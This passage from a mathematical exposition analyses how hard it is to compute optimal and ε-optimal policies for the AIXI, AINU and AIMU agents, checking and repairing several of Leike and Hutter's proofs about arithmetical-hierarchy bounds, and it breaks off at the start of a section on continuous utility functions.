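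We can also reuse the program from the previous proof to show that the iterative value is not always limit computable. Consider an environment that first shows the agent $n$ ones and a 0, with probability $2^{-n-1}$ and no reward. It then runs program $n$ on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and gives a reward of 1 each time a run halts. If a run never halts, the agent receives no further percepts. After the 0, the iterative value is 1 if program $n$ halts on every input, and 0 otherwise. Whether a program halts on every input is a $\Pi_2$-complete question, so no program can compute estimates that always converge to this value. The recursive value still counts the rewards received before a run that never halts. If the program halts on the first ten inputs and runs forever on the eleventh, the recursive value under the same discount is $1 - 2^{-10}$, or about 0.999. An ordinary program can approximate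 it by counting how many runs have halted so far.

With a fixed finite lifetime $m$, the iterative value needs no limit. It is $f(m)$ divided by the usual denominator, which Leike and Hutter note is limit computable. The agent in the example would still take $\beta$ with a lifetime of two steps or more, so a finite lifetime lowers the value's level in the arithmetical hierarchy but does not correct the agent's choice. The iterative value also matters for goals in general, because a goal that drops to zero whenever a history ends, however late, is discontinuous.

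### A known environment that never ends

For AIMU, which acts in a known computable environment $\mu$ that never ends, the two values are the same and a program can compute them. The argument uses the effective horizon, the number of steps that hold all but a fraction $\delta$ of the remaining discount weight:

$$H_t(\delta) = \min\{H : \Gamma_{t+H}/\Gamma_t \le \delta\}.$$

We can compute the optimal value to within $\delta$ as follows. Rewards are at most 1, so everything beyond $H_t(\delta/2)$ steps contributes at most $\delta/2$. We ignore it and compute the value of the best actions up to that point. This takes finitely many sums and maxima of computable numbers, so we can calculate it to within another $\delta/2$. With the weights $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, ten steps are enough to make the ignored part smaller than a thousandth.

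Leike and Hutter state this result for any computable discount function, but it also requires the tail sums $\Gamma_t$ to be computable, and a computable discount function can have uncomputable tail sums. For example, let $\gamma_s$ be the sum of $2^{-e}$ over the programs $e \le s$ that have halted within $s$ steps and that no earlier weight has counted. A program can compute every $\gamma_s$, but the weights add up to the sum of $2^{-e}$ over all halting programs, which is uncomputable. Each tail sum is this total minus finitely many computable weights, so it is uncomputable too. The tail sums are computable for the common discount functions, including geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = t^{-2}$ and a finite lifetime.

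Given such a discount, we can cut off the future for AIXI as well, and the rewards we ignore are just as negligible. The value is still only limit computable because the probabilities within the horizon are ratios of $\xi$-probabilities, so the difficulty comes from AIXI's beliefs rather than the length of its future. The same cutoff does not work for the iterative value in an environment with gaps, because an ending beyond the horizon can still change the value. For example, an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step and ends after a billion steps has an iterative value of 0, even if discounting makes the rewards that far away negligible.

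## Why is the exactly best action harder to find than a nearly best one?

Let $V_*(h)$ be the optimal recursive value after a history $h$, and let $V_*(ha)$ be the value of taking action $a$ next and acting optimally from then on. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest $V_*(ha)$. An ordinary program can produce estimates that converge to each $V_*(ha)$, by the same argument as for $V_*(h)$. But two actions may have exactly the same value, which Leike and Hutter call an argmax tie. The agent loses nothing by taking either one, but it is hard to find out that they are tied.

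### How a tie can stay hidden

Ties can make an exactly best action hard to find even in a known, computable environment that never ends. Suppose the agent chooses once, at step 1, between actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If it takes $\alpha$, the environment runs a program $m$, one step of computation per time step, and gives a reward of 1 when $m$ halts. If it takes $\beta$, the environment does the same with another program $n$. There are no other rewards, and the discount weights are $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$. A program that halts after $s$ steps makes its action worth $2^{-s}$, and a program that never halts makes its action worth 0.

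Both values are computable, because running a program for $k$ steps gives the value of its action to within $2^{-k}$. The better action is the one whose program halts first. If neither program has halted after 1,000 steps, the two values differ by less than $2^{-1000}$, and they may be equal. If they differ, we will find out when the first program halts, but if they are equal because neither program ever halts, we will wait forever.

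An ordinary program can still settle on an optimal action here if we let it revise its answer. It puts the actions in a fixed order, approximates all their values more and more closely, and strikes out an action as soon as it can confirm that another one is worth more. Its answer is always the first action that it has not struck out. It eventually strikes out every suboptimal action and never strikes out an optimal one, so its final answer is optimal. With $N$ actions, the answer changes at most $N-1$ times. This works for AIMU in general, so an exactly optimal AIMU is limit computable.

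An ordinary program cannot rule out any action for AIXI, because its estimates of $V_*(ha)$ converge with no known bound on the error, and an action with a lower estimate now may have a higher one later. The program could output the action with the highest estimate at each moment. After some point it would output only optimal actions, because the estimates for all the others would stay below the best. But suppose two optimal actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, are both worth exactly 0.5, and the $k$-th estimate is 0.5 for $\alpha$ and $0.5 + (-1)^k/k$ for $\beta$. The program then switches between them forever, so it never settles on a policy, which must give one action for each history.

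A machine with a halting oracle can bound the error of these estimates, so it can strike out actions just as an ordinary program does for AIMU. Like that program, it cannot determine whether it has made its last change. An exactly optimal AIXI is therefore one level harder to compute than the estimates of its value.

### An optimal policy one level up

Leike and Hutter prove this for every level at once: if the optimal value is in $\Delta_n$, there is an optimal policy in $\Delta_{n+1}$. They fix an order $\succ$ on the actions, where $a' \succ a$ means that the agent prefers $a'$ in a tie, and define the policy $\pi$ by

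$$\pi(h) = a \iff \begin{cases} V_*(ha) > V_*(ha') & \text{for every } a' \succ a, \text{ and}\\ V_*(ha) \ge V_*(ha') & \text{for every } a' \text{ with } a \succ a'. \end{cases}$$

To be chosen, an action must have a higher value than every action before it in the order and at least as high a value as every action after it. Only the first of the best actions meets both conditions.

If the value function is in $\Delta_n$, then testing whether one action's value is strictly greater than another's is in $\Sigma_n$, and testing whether it is at least as great is in $\Pi_n$. Both classes are contained in $\Delta_{n+1}$. A machine with an oracle for a $\Sigma_n$-complete problem can settle each comparison with one query, and there are only finitely many actions to compare, so there is an optimal policy in $\Delta_{n+1}$. AIXI's value function is in $\Delta_2$, so AIXI has an optimal policy in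 $\Delta_3$.

The extra level is needed only for ties. If only finitely many histories had a tie for the best action, a program could store a list of them with an optimal action for each. For any other history, one action is strictly better than the rest, and a machine that can approximate the values can search until it confirms which one. The exactly optimal policy would then be in $\Delta_n$, like the value itself. Leike and Hutter leave open whether some universal mixture gives iterative AIXI only finitely many ties, and whether some mixture gives it infinitely many.

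### A nearly best action at the same level

If the agent accepts a small loss, it can ignore ties. Leike and Hutter's second theorem states that if the optimal value is in $\Delta_n$, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy in $\Delta_n$. Their idea is to approximate the value of each action to within $\varepsilon/2$ and take the action with the highest approximation. Let $q_a$ be the approximation for the chosen action $a$, and $q_b$ the one for a truly best action $b$. Then

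$$V_*(ha) > q_a - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \ge q_b - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} > V_*(hb) - \varepsilon ,$$

so the choice costs less than $\varepsilon$. The approximations are rational numbers, so a machine can compare them exactly, and if two of them are equal it can use a fixed order.

(The formal version of the proof looks for suitable approximations on a grid of multiples of $\varepsilon/2$. It assumes that a machine can decide whether a grid point lies strictly within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true value, which brings back the problem of equality at the boundary. It is simpler to use whatever number a fixed approximating program prints.)

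For AIXI, this argument uses a machine with a halting oracle, but an ordinary program can reach a nearly best action by being slow to switch. It keeps its current action until another action's estimate is more than $\varepsilon/2$ higher, then moves to the action with the highest estimate. Eventually all the estimates stay within $\varepsilon/8$ of their limits. If the program switches after that, the new action is at most $\varepsilon/4$ worse than the best, and no other estimate can ever exceed its estimate by more than $\varepsilon/2$, so the program never switches again. The final action is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best, because otherwise the estimate for a better action would eventually have triggered a switch. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the estimates that kept overtaking each other above cause no more switches once they differ by less than 0.05.

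The two theorems turn the levels of the values into upper bounds for the policies.

| Agent | Optimal value | Optimal policy | $\varepsilon$-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU | $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ |
| AINU and AIXI | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| Iterative AINU and AIXI | $\Pi_2$, so also $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |

The row for AIMU assumes that the discount's tail sums are computable. AIMU has no separate iterative row because the two values agree when the environment never ends. With a finite lifetime, the iterative agents drop to $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_2$.

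Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that if a finite lifetime $m$ is fixed, only finitely many policies differ in the first $m$ steps. An optimal one fits in a finite table, so some program computes it, though we may have no way to tell which one. Leike and Hutter therefore treat the lifetime as an input and ask how hard it is to produce an optimal policy for every $m$.

### Small losses add up

The proof for $\varepsilon$-optimal policies has a gap. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value after every history. The proof shows that each action loses less than $\varepsilon$ in value *if the agent acts optimally afterwards*. But the agent keeps using the same rule, so it may lose a little at every later step too. The proof is the same in the 2015 paper, Leike's thesis and the 2017 paper, and none of them adds up these losses.

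We can add them up using the recursion for the value. Let $V(\pi, h)$ be the value of the policy $\pi$, and suppose that its action at step $k$ always costs at most $\delta_k$, in the sense that $V_*(h) - V_*(ha) \le \delta_k$. Write $L(h) = V_*(h) - V(\pi,h)$ for the total loss after a history $h$ that ends just before step $t$. If $a$ is the action that $\pi$ takes next, then

$$L(h) = \big[V_*(h) - V_*(ha)\big] + \frac{\Gamma_{t+1}}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)\, L(hae),$$

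where $\nu(e \mid h,a)$ is the probability of the next percept $e$. The bracket is the cost of this action, and the rest is the expected loss from later ones. The bracket is at most $\delta_t$, and the probabilities sum to at most 1. Applying the same equation to the later losses, again and again, gives

$$L(h) \;\le\; \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_t}\, \delta_k .$$

After we apply it up to step $m$, the loss not yet accounted for is at most $\Gamma_{m+1}/\Gamma_t$, which tends to zero as $m$ grows. If every $\delta_k$ is zero, the total loss is zero, so always taking a best action gives an optimal policy.

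With geometric discounting, $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_t = \gamma^{k-t}$, and a constant tolerance $\delta$ can reduce the agent's value by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\,\delta$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. The loss can be that large in an environment where $\alpha$ always gives a reward of 1 and $\beta$ always gives 0. Taking $\beta$ once and $\alpha$ forever after is worth 0.99, compared with 1 for always taking $\alpha$. Let $\varepsilon = 0.02$, so that the approximations may be off by almost 0.01. The machine may then print 0.994 for $\alpha$ and 0.996 for $\beta$ after every history. The agent takes $\beta$ every time and never receives any reward, so its value is 0 instead of at least 0.98. Rounding to a grid does not prevent this, because two values between the same grid points can count as tied, and the fixed order may put the worse action first.

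With geometric discounting, a constant tolerance of $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ works, which is a hundred times smaller than $\varepsilon$ in the example. For slower discounting, no constant works. With $\gamma_t = t^{-2}$, a single reward at step $t$ is at most $1/t$ of the remaining weight. If the tolerance is 0.001, then after step 1,000 each single choice of $\beta$ loses less than the tolerance, so a policy that takes $\beta$ from then on passes the test at every step but receives no reward.

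The theorem is still true for the recursive value, because the tolerance can shrink. If we set $\delta_k = \varepsilon\, 2^{-k}$, then since $\Gamma_k \le \Gamma_t$ for $k \ge t$, the total loss is at most

$$\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \varepsilon\, 2^{-k} = \varepsilon\, 2^{1-t} \le \varepsilon .$$

The machine can determine the current step from the length of the history and approximate the values to within $\delta_k/2$. A function in $\Delta_n$ can be approximated to any precision, so the policy stays in $\Delta_n$ even though the required precision grows by one binary digit per step.

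### The iterative value has a deeper problem

This repair relies on the recursion, which the iterative value does not satisfy. The iterative value counts a reward only if the history never ends, so the agent's later actions affect how much its earlier rewards count. But the value no longer includes rewards the agent has already received.

For example, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at step 1 whatever it does, and chooses between two actions at step 2. The safe action leads to an endless history with no more rewards. With probability 0.1, the gamble leads to a reward of 1 at every step, and otherwise the environment ends immediately. The discount weights are again $2^{-t}$.

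| Action at step 2 | Iterative value from step 1 | Iterative value from step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The safe action is better from step 1 because it preserves the reward of 1, but the gamble is better from step 2 because that reward no longer appears in the value. No policy has the highest iterative value after both histories. A policy that plays safe falls short by 0.1 after step 1, and a policy that gambles falls short by 0.4 at the start. So for $\varepsilon \le 0.1$, this environment does not even have an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy at any level of the hierarchy.

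The levels in the last row of the earlier table hold if we read them as describing a rule for single actions. Under this rule, the agent takes an action at each step whose iterative value is highest, or nearly highest, assuming that it will then follow the best plan. The proofs place this rule in $\Delta_4$ and its approximate version in $\Delta_3$. In the example, though, an agent following the rule takes the gamble, so its iterative value at the start is 0.1 when 0.5 was possible. The recursive value avoids this problem because a reward counts the same whatever happens later.

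### Letting the tolerance go to zero

Leike and Hutter remark that $\varepsilon$ may tend to zero over time at any computable rate without changing the level of the policy. The policy's value then converges to the optimal value. They conclude in their 2015 paper that the limitation to $\varepsilon$-optimal policies is "not very restrictive".

The bound on accumulated losses confirms the remark for the recursive value. With tolerances $\varepsilon\,2^{-k}$, the total loss from step $t$ on is at most $\varepsilon\,2^{1-t}$, a bound that halves with every step. For any other decreasing computable rate $\varepsilon(t)$, the tolerances $\delta_k = \varepsilon(k)\,2^{-k}$ keep the loss from step $t$ on at or below $\varepsilon(t)$. For AIXI, the policies that use these tolerances are all limit computable.

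Such a policy may still choose a worse action when the best one is ahead by less than the current tolerance, and this may happen infinitely often. Making the tolerance shrink faster does not solve this in general. Suppose we had a computable lower bound $g(h) > 0$ such that after any history $h$, the values of two actions are either equal or at least $g(h)$ apart. A machine that approximates each value to within less than $g(h)/4$ could then detect ties, because the approximations differ by less than $g(h)/2$ if the values are equal and by more than $g(h)/2$ if they are not. It could break ties in a fixed order and so compute an exactly optimal policy without going up a level. So wherever the exact policy is harder to compute, the nonzero differences between action values have no computable positive lower bound. In the example with two programs, we could use such a bound to work out how long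 to wait for either of them to halt.

Convergence also guarantees little about an agent's early mistakes, because it compares the policy only with what is still possible after the current history. Suppose that, with geometric discounting at 0.99, the agent chooses between two actions at step 1. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to the same rewards only through step 459. Since $0.99^{459}$ is slightly below 0.01, choosing the second action lowers the value by less than 0.01. An agent with $\varepsilon(1) = 0.01$ may choose it, but an exactly optimal agent never would. From step 460 on, every action is worth 0, so the agent's policy is optimal even though it never receives another reward. If the initial tolerance were one in a million, such a loss could still begin as early as step 1,376.

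Whether "not very restrictive" is fair therefore depends on how far we trust the discount function. Under that discounting, the agent loses at most $\varepsilon(1)$ over its whole life, and we can make this as small as we like. But the loss may be very large to someone who gives the distant future more weight than the discount function does.

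## Are these levels the lowest possible?

The levels found so far are upper bounds, because each comes from one way of computing a policy and another method might give a lower level. To rule this out, we need lower bounds, and Leike and Hutter prove several.

| Policy | Upper bound | Lower bound | Where the lower bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, optimal | $\Delta_3$ | not computable | every universal machine |
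| AIXI, ε-optimal | $\Delta_2$ | $\Sigma_1$-hard | a chosen machine and a chosen $\varepsilon$ |
| AINU, optimal | $\Delta_3$ | $\Pi_2$-hard | a chosen environment, if ties go to $\alpha$ |
| Iterative AIXI, ε-optimal | $\Delta_3$ | $\Pi_2$-hard | a chosen machine and a chosen $\varepsilon$ |
| Iterative AINU, optimal | $\Delta_4$ | $\Sigma_3$-hard | a chosen environment, if ties go to $\alpha$ |

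Most of these bounds come with a condition, and some of the conditions turn out to be removable.

### No version of AIXI is computable

Suppose a program could compute an AIXI policy $\pi$. We could then build an environment $\mu$ that runs this program alongside the agent. This environment gives a reward of 0 until the agent first does something $\pi$ would not do, then a reward of 1 at that step and every later one. Since $\pi$ is computable, so is $\mu$, and the universal mixture $\xi$ contains it with some weight $w > 0$.

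When AIXI acts in $\mu$, it follows $\pi$ and so receives only zeros. Let $L_t$ be the probability that $\xi$ assigns to the first $t$ of these percepts. $L_t$ never increases, and it never falls below $w$ because $\mu$ assigns probability 1 to all of these percepts, so it converges to some limit $L \ge w$. After $t$ steps, the probability under $\xi$ that following $\pi$ will ever earn a reward is at most $1 - L/L_t$. This bound tends to zero, so the value of AIXI's policy also tends to zero.

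But the posterior weight of $\mu$ in $\xi$ after $t$ steps is $w/L_t$, which is at least $w$, and in $\mu$ a single deviation earns a reward of 1 forever. Deviating therefore always has value at least $w$. The value of following $\pi$ eventually drops below $w$, however small $w$ is, and from then on $\pi$ is not optimal. This contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ is an AIXI policy.

Leike and Hutter derive the vanishing value from Hutter's general theorem that the value estimated with $\xi$ converges to the true value for whatever policy the agent follows. The proof requires only that $w$ is positive, so it works for every universal machine. Leike sees a general pattern in which a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

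This proof does not cover ε-optimal policies, since an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ may ignore a gain of $2^{-1000}$. We can cover them with a different environment. Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, and let $\mu$ give a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one $\pi$ would take, and 0 otherwise. After any history, let $H$ be large enough that the next $H$ steps hold at least 99% of the remaining discount weight. Over those steps, $\mu$ gives only zeros if the agent follows $\pi$ throughout, and only ones if it contradicts $\pi$ at every step.

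Whenever $\xi$ assigns the correct rewards a probability below 99% in one of these two cases, we let the agent carry out that case. The correct rewards arrive, and the probability of the whole history under $\xi$ is multiplied by less than 0.99. That probability never falls below $w$, so this can happen only finitely many times (fewer than 69,000 if $w = 2^{-1000}$). So there is a history after which $\xi$ assigns the correct rewards a probability of at least 99% in both cases. At that point, following $\pi$ is worth at most 0.02, and contradicting it is worth at least 0.98.

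If we replace 1% with a smaller number, the loss gets as close to 1 as we like. So for every universal machine and every $\varepsilon < 1$, no computable policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal for AIXI, provided the discount weights never run out. The history after which $\pi$ loses this much may be one that $\pi$ would never produce, but an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy has to do well after those histories too.

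### Near-optimal agents that solve the halting problem

A problem can be undecidable and still be easier than the halting problem, so a $\Sigma_1$-hardness result tells us more than uncomputability does. Leike and Hutter prove one for a specially chosen universal machine. They construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ until the agent first observes a 0. If this happens after $n$ ones, the agent's next action decides its future:

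- After $\alpha$, the agent receives a reward of 1/2 at every step.
- After $\beta$, the environment runs program $n$. If the program halts, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, and if it doesn't, there are no more percepts.

An environment that waits for a program to halt before it continues is lower semicomputable, so $\nu$ is in AIXI's class. Leike and Hutter then define a new mixture,

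$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\xi .$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps at least an eighth of the weight it had in $\xi$.

$\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to the history up to the agent's choice, so their weights stay in the ratio 4 to 1, and $\nu$ has 4/5 of the agent's belief. We know only that the values $\xi$ predicts for the two actions lie between 0 and 1, which is enough for the argument.

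| | Value of $\alpha$ | Value of $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Program $n$ halts | at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | at least 0.8 |
| Program $n$ never halts | at least 0.4 | at most 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |

The right action is better by at least 0.2. Leike and Hutter get a gap of 1/8 because they use the weights 1/2 and 1/8 without dividing by their sum. In their calculation, if the program halts, $\beta$ is worth at least 1/2 and $\alpha$ at most 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. If it never halts, $\alpha$ is worth at least 1/4 and $\beta$ at most 1/8. The error is harmless because it understates the gap.

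They then set $\varepsilon = 1/9$, which is just below 1/8. A policy that took the wrong action would lose more than $\varepsilon$, however well it acted afterwards. So every 1/9-optimal policy takes $\beta$ exactly when program $n$ halts, and we can solve the halting problem by looking up what the policy does after $n$ ones and a 0. An exactly optimal policy is also 1/9-optimal, so the same holds for it. The two actions never have equal values, so ties don't matter. Giving $\nu$ a larger share of the belief brings the gap between the values closer to 1/2, so for any $\varepsilon < 1/2$ some universal mixture gives the same result.

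For the iterative value, a small change to $\nu$ makes the problem one level harder. After $\beta$, the environment runs program $n$ on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and gives a reward of 1 each time a run halts. As we saw, the iterative value of $\beta$ in $\nu$ is then 1 if program $n$ halts on every input and 0 otherwise, so the numbers in the table still apply. Every 1/9-optimal iterative policy therefore decides a $\Pi_2$-complete question, so no such policy is limit computable.

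As we saw, some environments have no ε-optimal policy under the iterative value. This does not affect the result when we apply it to the rule for single actions, because the gap is between the values of the two actions.

### Hardness that comes from the tie rule

For exactly optimal AINU, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that first picks a number $n$ with probability $2^{-n-1}$ and shows the agent $n$ ones followed by a 0, with no reward. If the agent then takes action $\beta$, it receives a reward of 1 at every step. If it takes $\alpha$, the environment picks a number $i$ with probability $2^{-i-1}$ and runs a check that depends on $n$ and $i$, which we can take to be running program $n$ on input $i$. If the program halts, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, and otherwise it receives no reward.

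The value of $\alpha$ is the total probability of the inputs on which program $n$ halts. For example, if the program runs forever only on input 9, the value is $1 - 2^{-10}$, or about 0.999. It equals 1, the value of $\beta$, only if the program halts on every input. Leike and Hutter assume that the agent takes $\alpha$ when the two actions tie. The agent therefore takes $\alpha$ exactly when program $n$ halts on every input, which makes the policy $\Pi_2$-hard.

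But $\beta$ is never worse than $\alpha$ in this environment, and no other choice makes any difference. A policy that always takes $\beta$ is therefore optimal, and it is trivial to compute. All of the hardness comes from the agent's preference for $\alpha$ in a tie. Leike and Hutter say that how the agent breaks ties is irrelevant. This is true for the reward it collects, but their theorem shows that tie-breaking affects computability.

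The $\Sigma_3$-hardness proof for iterative AINU has the same weakness. Taking $\alpha$ gives a reward of 0 forever. After $\beta$, the environment picks a random number $i$ and runs a program, which depends on $n$ and $i$, on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. It gives a reward of 1 until a run gets stuck. The iterative value of $\beta$ is positive exactly when, for some $i$, the program halts on every input. This is a $\Sigma_3$ statement, and an agent that prefers $\alpha$ in a tie takes $\beta$ exactly when it is true. But $\beta$ is never worth less than 0, so always taking $\beta$ is again optimal.

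The two theorems show that one particular optimal policy is hard to compute. They leave open whether some other optimal policy is easy to compute in every environment.

### Environments that are hard under every tie rule

We can build environments in which each action is sometimes strictly better, and no easy policy always picks the better one.

The idea is easiest to see for AIMU, for which Leike and Hutter give no lower bound. The environment shows the agent $n$ ones and a 0, as before, and the agent then chooses between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The environment next runs program $n$ on the input $n$, one step of computation per time step. The agent receives a single reward of 1 if it chose $\alpha$ and the program halts with output 0, or if it chose $\beta$ and the program halts with output 1. Otherwise, it receives no reward. This environment is computable and never ends.

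Suppose some computable policy is optimal in it. We can then write a program that, on input $n$, outputs 1 if the policy takes $\alpha$ after $n$ ones and a 0, and outputs 0 if it takes $\beta$. Let $d$ be this program's number. If the policy takes $\alpha$ after $d$ ones and a 0, then program $d$ outputs 1 on input $d$, so only $\beta$ earns the reward. If the policy takes $\beta$, the program outputs 0 and only $\alpha$ earns it. Either way the policy is not optimal. So no optimal policy in this environment is computable, however the agent breaks ties, and $\Delta_2$ is the lowest $\Delta$ level that works for AIMU in general.

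For AINU, we use the same argument one level up, with programs that can consult a halting oracle. Let $A$ be the set of all $n$ such that oracle program $n$ halts with output 0 on input $n$, and let $B$ be the set of all $n$ such that it halts with output 1. Both sets are in $\Sigma_2$, and they are disjoint. No set in $\Delta_2$ can contain all of $A$ and none of $B$. Otherwise, a halting oracle could decide that set, so some oracle program would output 1 on its members and 0 on everything else, and the program's output on its own number would be wrong.

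The environment cannot consult an oracle, but it can test membership in $A$ and $B$ indirectly. The statement "$n$ is not in $B$" is in $\Pi_2$, and halting on every input is $\Pi_2$-complete, so we can compute from $n$ an ordinary program $p_n$ that halts on every input exactly if $n$ is not in $B$. Likewise, we can compute a program $q_n$ for $A$. After either action, the environment picks $i$ with probability $2^{-i-1}$, then runs $p_n$ on input $i$ if the agent took $\alpha$, or $q_n$ if it took $\beta$. If the program halts, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. If it doesn't, nothing more happens.

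| | Value of $\alpha$ | Value of $\beta$ | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ is in $A$ | 1 | below 1 | only $\alpha$ |
| $n$ is in $B$ | below 1 | 1 | only $\beta$ |
| $n$ is in neither | 1 | 1 | both |

For any optimal policy, the set of $n$ at which it takes $\alpha$ contains all of $A$ and none of $B$, so this set is not in $\Delta_2$. Therefore no optimal policy in this environment is limit computable, however it breaks ties.

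The result for iterative AINU can be repaired in the same way. We define $A$ and $B$ using programs with an oracle for a $\Sigma_2$-complete problem, which makes both sets $\Sigma_3$, and no set in $\Delta_3$ can separate them. Each action now leads to a test like the one after $\beta$ in Leike and Hutter's environment, with $\alpha$ testing for $A$ and $\beta$ testing for $B$. The iterative value of $\alpha$ is positive exactly if $n$ is in $A$, and likewise for $\beta$ and $B$, so no optimal policy is in $\Delta_3$. Conflict between earlier and later plans can rule out an optimal iterative policy, but it does not arise here because the agent earns nothing before its choice and cannot influence anything afterwards.

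### Is AIXI itself limit computable?

Leike and Hutter state in the abstract of their 2017 paper that AIXI is not limit computable. But the paper's best lower bound for recursive AIXI is $\Sigma_1$-hardness, which does not rule out limit computability. The halting problem is also $\Sigma_1$-hard, yet it is limit computable, since an algorithm can answer "no" and switch to "yes" if it sees the program halt. Their bounds allow an exactly optimal AIXI to be anywhere from $\Delta_2$ to $\Delta_3$.

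The claim seems to come from Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper, where it was justified. They defined AIXI by the iterative value and proved that, for a chosen machine, even ε-optimal AIXI with discounting is $\Pi_2$-hard. In the 2017 paper they switched to the recursive value, which they consider arguably the correct one, and under which ε-optimal AIXI *is* limit computable. They kept the sentence in the abstract, but the theorem behind it now applies only to iterative AIXI.

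The results for AINU do not close the gap. They show that some environments are hard, but $\xi$ need not be one of them, even though it is in the class. Giving a hard environment a large weight in the mixture, as in the proof about the halting problem, may not work here. That proof works because the right action is better by a fixed amount, which the rest of the mixture cannot outweigh. In the environment with $p_n$ and $q_n$, the right action may be better by only $2^{-1000}$, so even a tiny advantage for another action in the rest of the mixture could reverse the choice.

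We can avoid this by making the rest of the mixture exactly indifferent. Assume for simplicity that there are only two actions. Let $\xi^{\text{swap}}$ be a copy of $\xi$ in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ trade places at one step, namely the step right after the agent first observes a 0. Let

$$\bar\xi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^{\text{swap}} .$$

The mixture $\bar\xi$ is universal because every environment keeps at least half of its weight. At the step in question, both actions lead to the same future under $\bar\xi$, an equal mixture of $\xi$ after $\alpha$ and $\xi$ after $\beta$. The two actions therefore have exactly the same value, even though that value is incomputable.

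Now let $\nu$ behave like $\xi$ until the first 0 and like the environment with $p_n$ and $q_n$ afterwards, and take the mixture $\tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar\xi$. When the agent has to choose, both halves still have equal weight. What the agent does after its choice has no effect on its rewards in $\nu$, so it can plan all later actions for $\bar\xi$ alone. If $h$ is the history so far, and $v_\alpha$ and $v_\beta$ are the values of the two actions in $\nu$, then

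$$V_*(h\alpha) - V_*(h\beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(v_\alpha - v_\beta).$$

The contributions of $\bar\xi$ cancel exactly. An optimal policy for this mixture must take $\alpha$ whenever $n$ is in $A$ and $\beta$ whenever $n$ is in $B$, so it is not limit computable. The claim in the abstract is therefore true of recursive AIXI for at least one universal mixture, however ties are broken. For that mixture, $\Delta_3$ is the lowest $\Delta$ level that contains an exactly optimal policy.

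### How much depends on the universal machine

If AIXI is hard for one universal machine, no better upper bound can hold for all machines, but the problem might be easier for another machine. The proofs above use machines that assign at least half of the agent's belief to an environment designed to be hard. Under a typical machine, that environment might have a weight of $2^{-1000}$, and the rest of the mixture would determine which action is better. The only lower bound here that holds for every machine is that no computable policy is optimal or, by the argument with 69,000 steps of learning, ε-optimal.

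Leike and Hutter end their paper with three open questions about whether these levels are the lowest possible. They ask whether some universal mixture makes the actions of iterative AIXI tie infinitely often, which they point out would raise the lower bound. The mixture $\bar\xi$ does this. The first 0 can come after any number of ones, so the two futures are identical after infinitely many histories, and identical futures have the same iterative value as well as the same recursive value. The mixture also raises the bound, because if we combine it with the repaired environment for iterative AINU, the differences cancel as before, and no rule that always picks an action with the highest iterative value is in $\Delta_3$.

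They also ask whether some universal mixture makes iterative AIXI tie only finitely many times. The constructions here don't settle this, because they only create ties. The corresponding question for recursive AIXI matters for the claim in the abstract. As we saw, an exactly optimal AIXI with only finitely many ties would be limit computable. So the claim may well fail for some universal machines, and proving it for all of them would require showing, among other things, that infinitely many ties are unavoidable.

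The remaining question is whether their lower bounds for $\overline{M}$, Solomonoff's prior without the programs that stop printing, and for its rescaled version hold for every universal machine. For $\overline{M}$ itself they do, if "universal" means that the machine $U$ can imitate any other machine $T$ once it has read a fixed prefix $s$ that stands for $T$. Let $T$ be the machine that reads $n$ ones and a 0, then runs program $n$ on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and prints a symbol each time a run halts. With random input, $T$ prints forever with probability

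$$c = \sum_{n \text{ halts on every input}} 2^{-n-1}.$$

The value of $\overline{M}$ for the empty string is the probability that $U$ prints forever. Inputs that begin with $s$ contribute $2^{-|s|}c$ to this probability, and all other inputs contribute the rest. A machine with a halting oracle can approximate both contributions from above. If $\overline{M}$ were limit computable, the machine could also compute their sum, and it could lower its two upper bounds until they added up to almost exactly that sum. Each bound would then be almost exact, so the machine could compute $c$ to any precision.

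But with $c$ and a halting oracle, we could decide which programs halt on every input. We start from 1, the sum of $2^{-n-1}$ over all $n$, and subtract $2^{-n-1}$ whenever we find with the oracle that program $n$ runs forever on some input. Once the total is less than $2^{-N-1}$ above $c$, every program up to $N$ whose term we have not subtracted must halt on every input. This would put a $\Pi_2$-complete problem in $\Delta_2$, which is impossible. The argument does not directly apply to the rescaled version of $\overline{M}$, because rescaling sets the probability of the empty string to 1.

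## Why must a computable goal be continuous?

The results so far concern one kind of goal, a discounted sum of rewards. A utility function is more general because it can assign any number to each whole history. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to such goals. The extended agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility, and its percepts need not contain a reward. The utility function must be continuous, however. Without continuity, an agent may have no optimal policy, and no machine, even one with a halting oracle, can compute the utility of every infinite history.

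### When infinite histories are close

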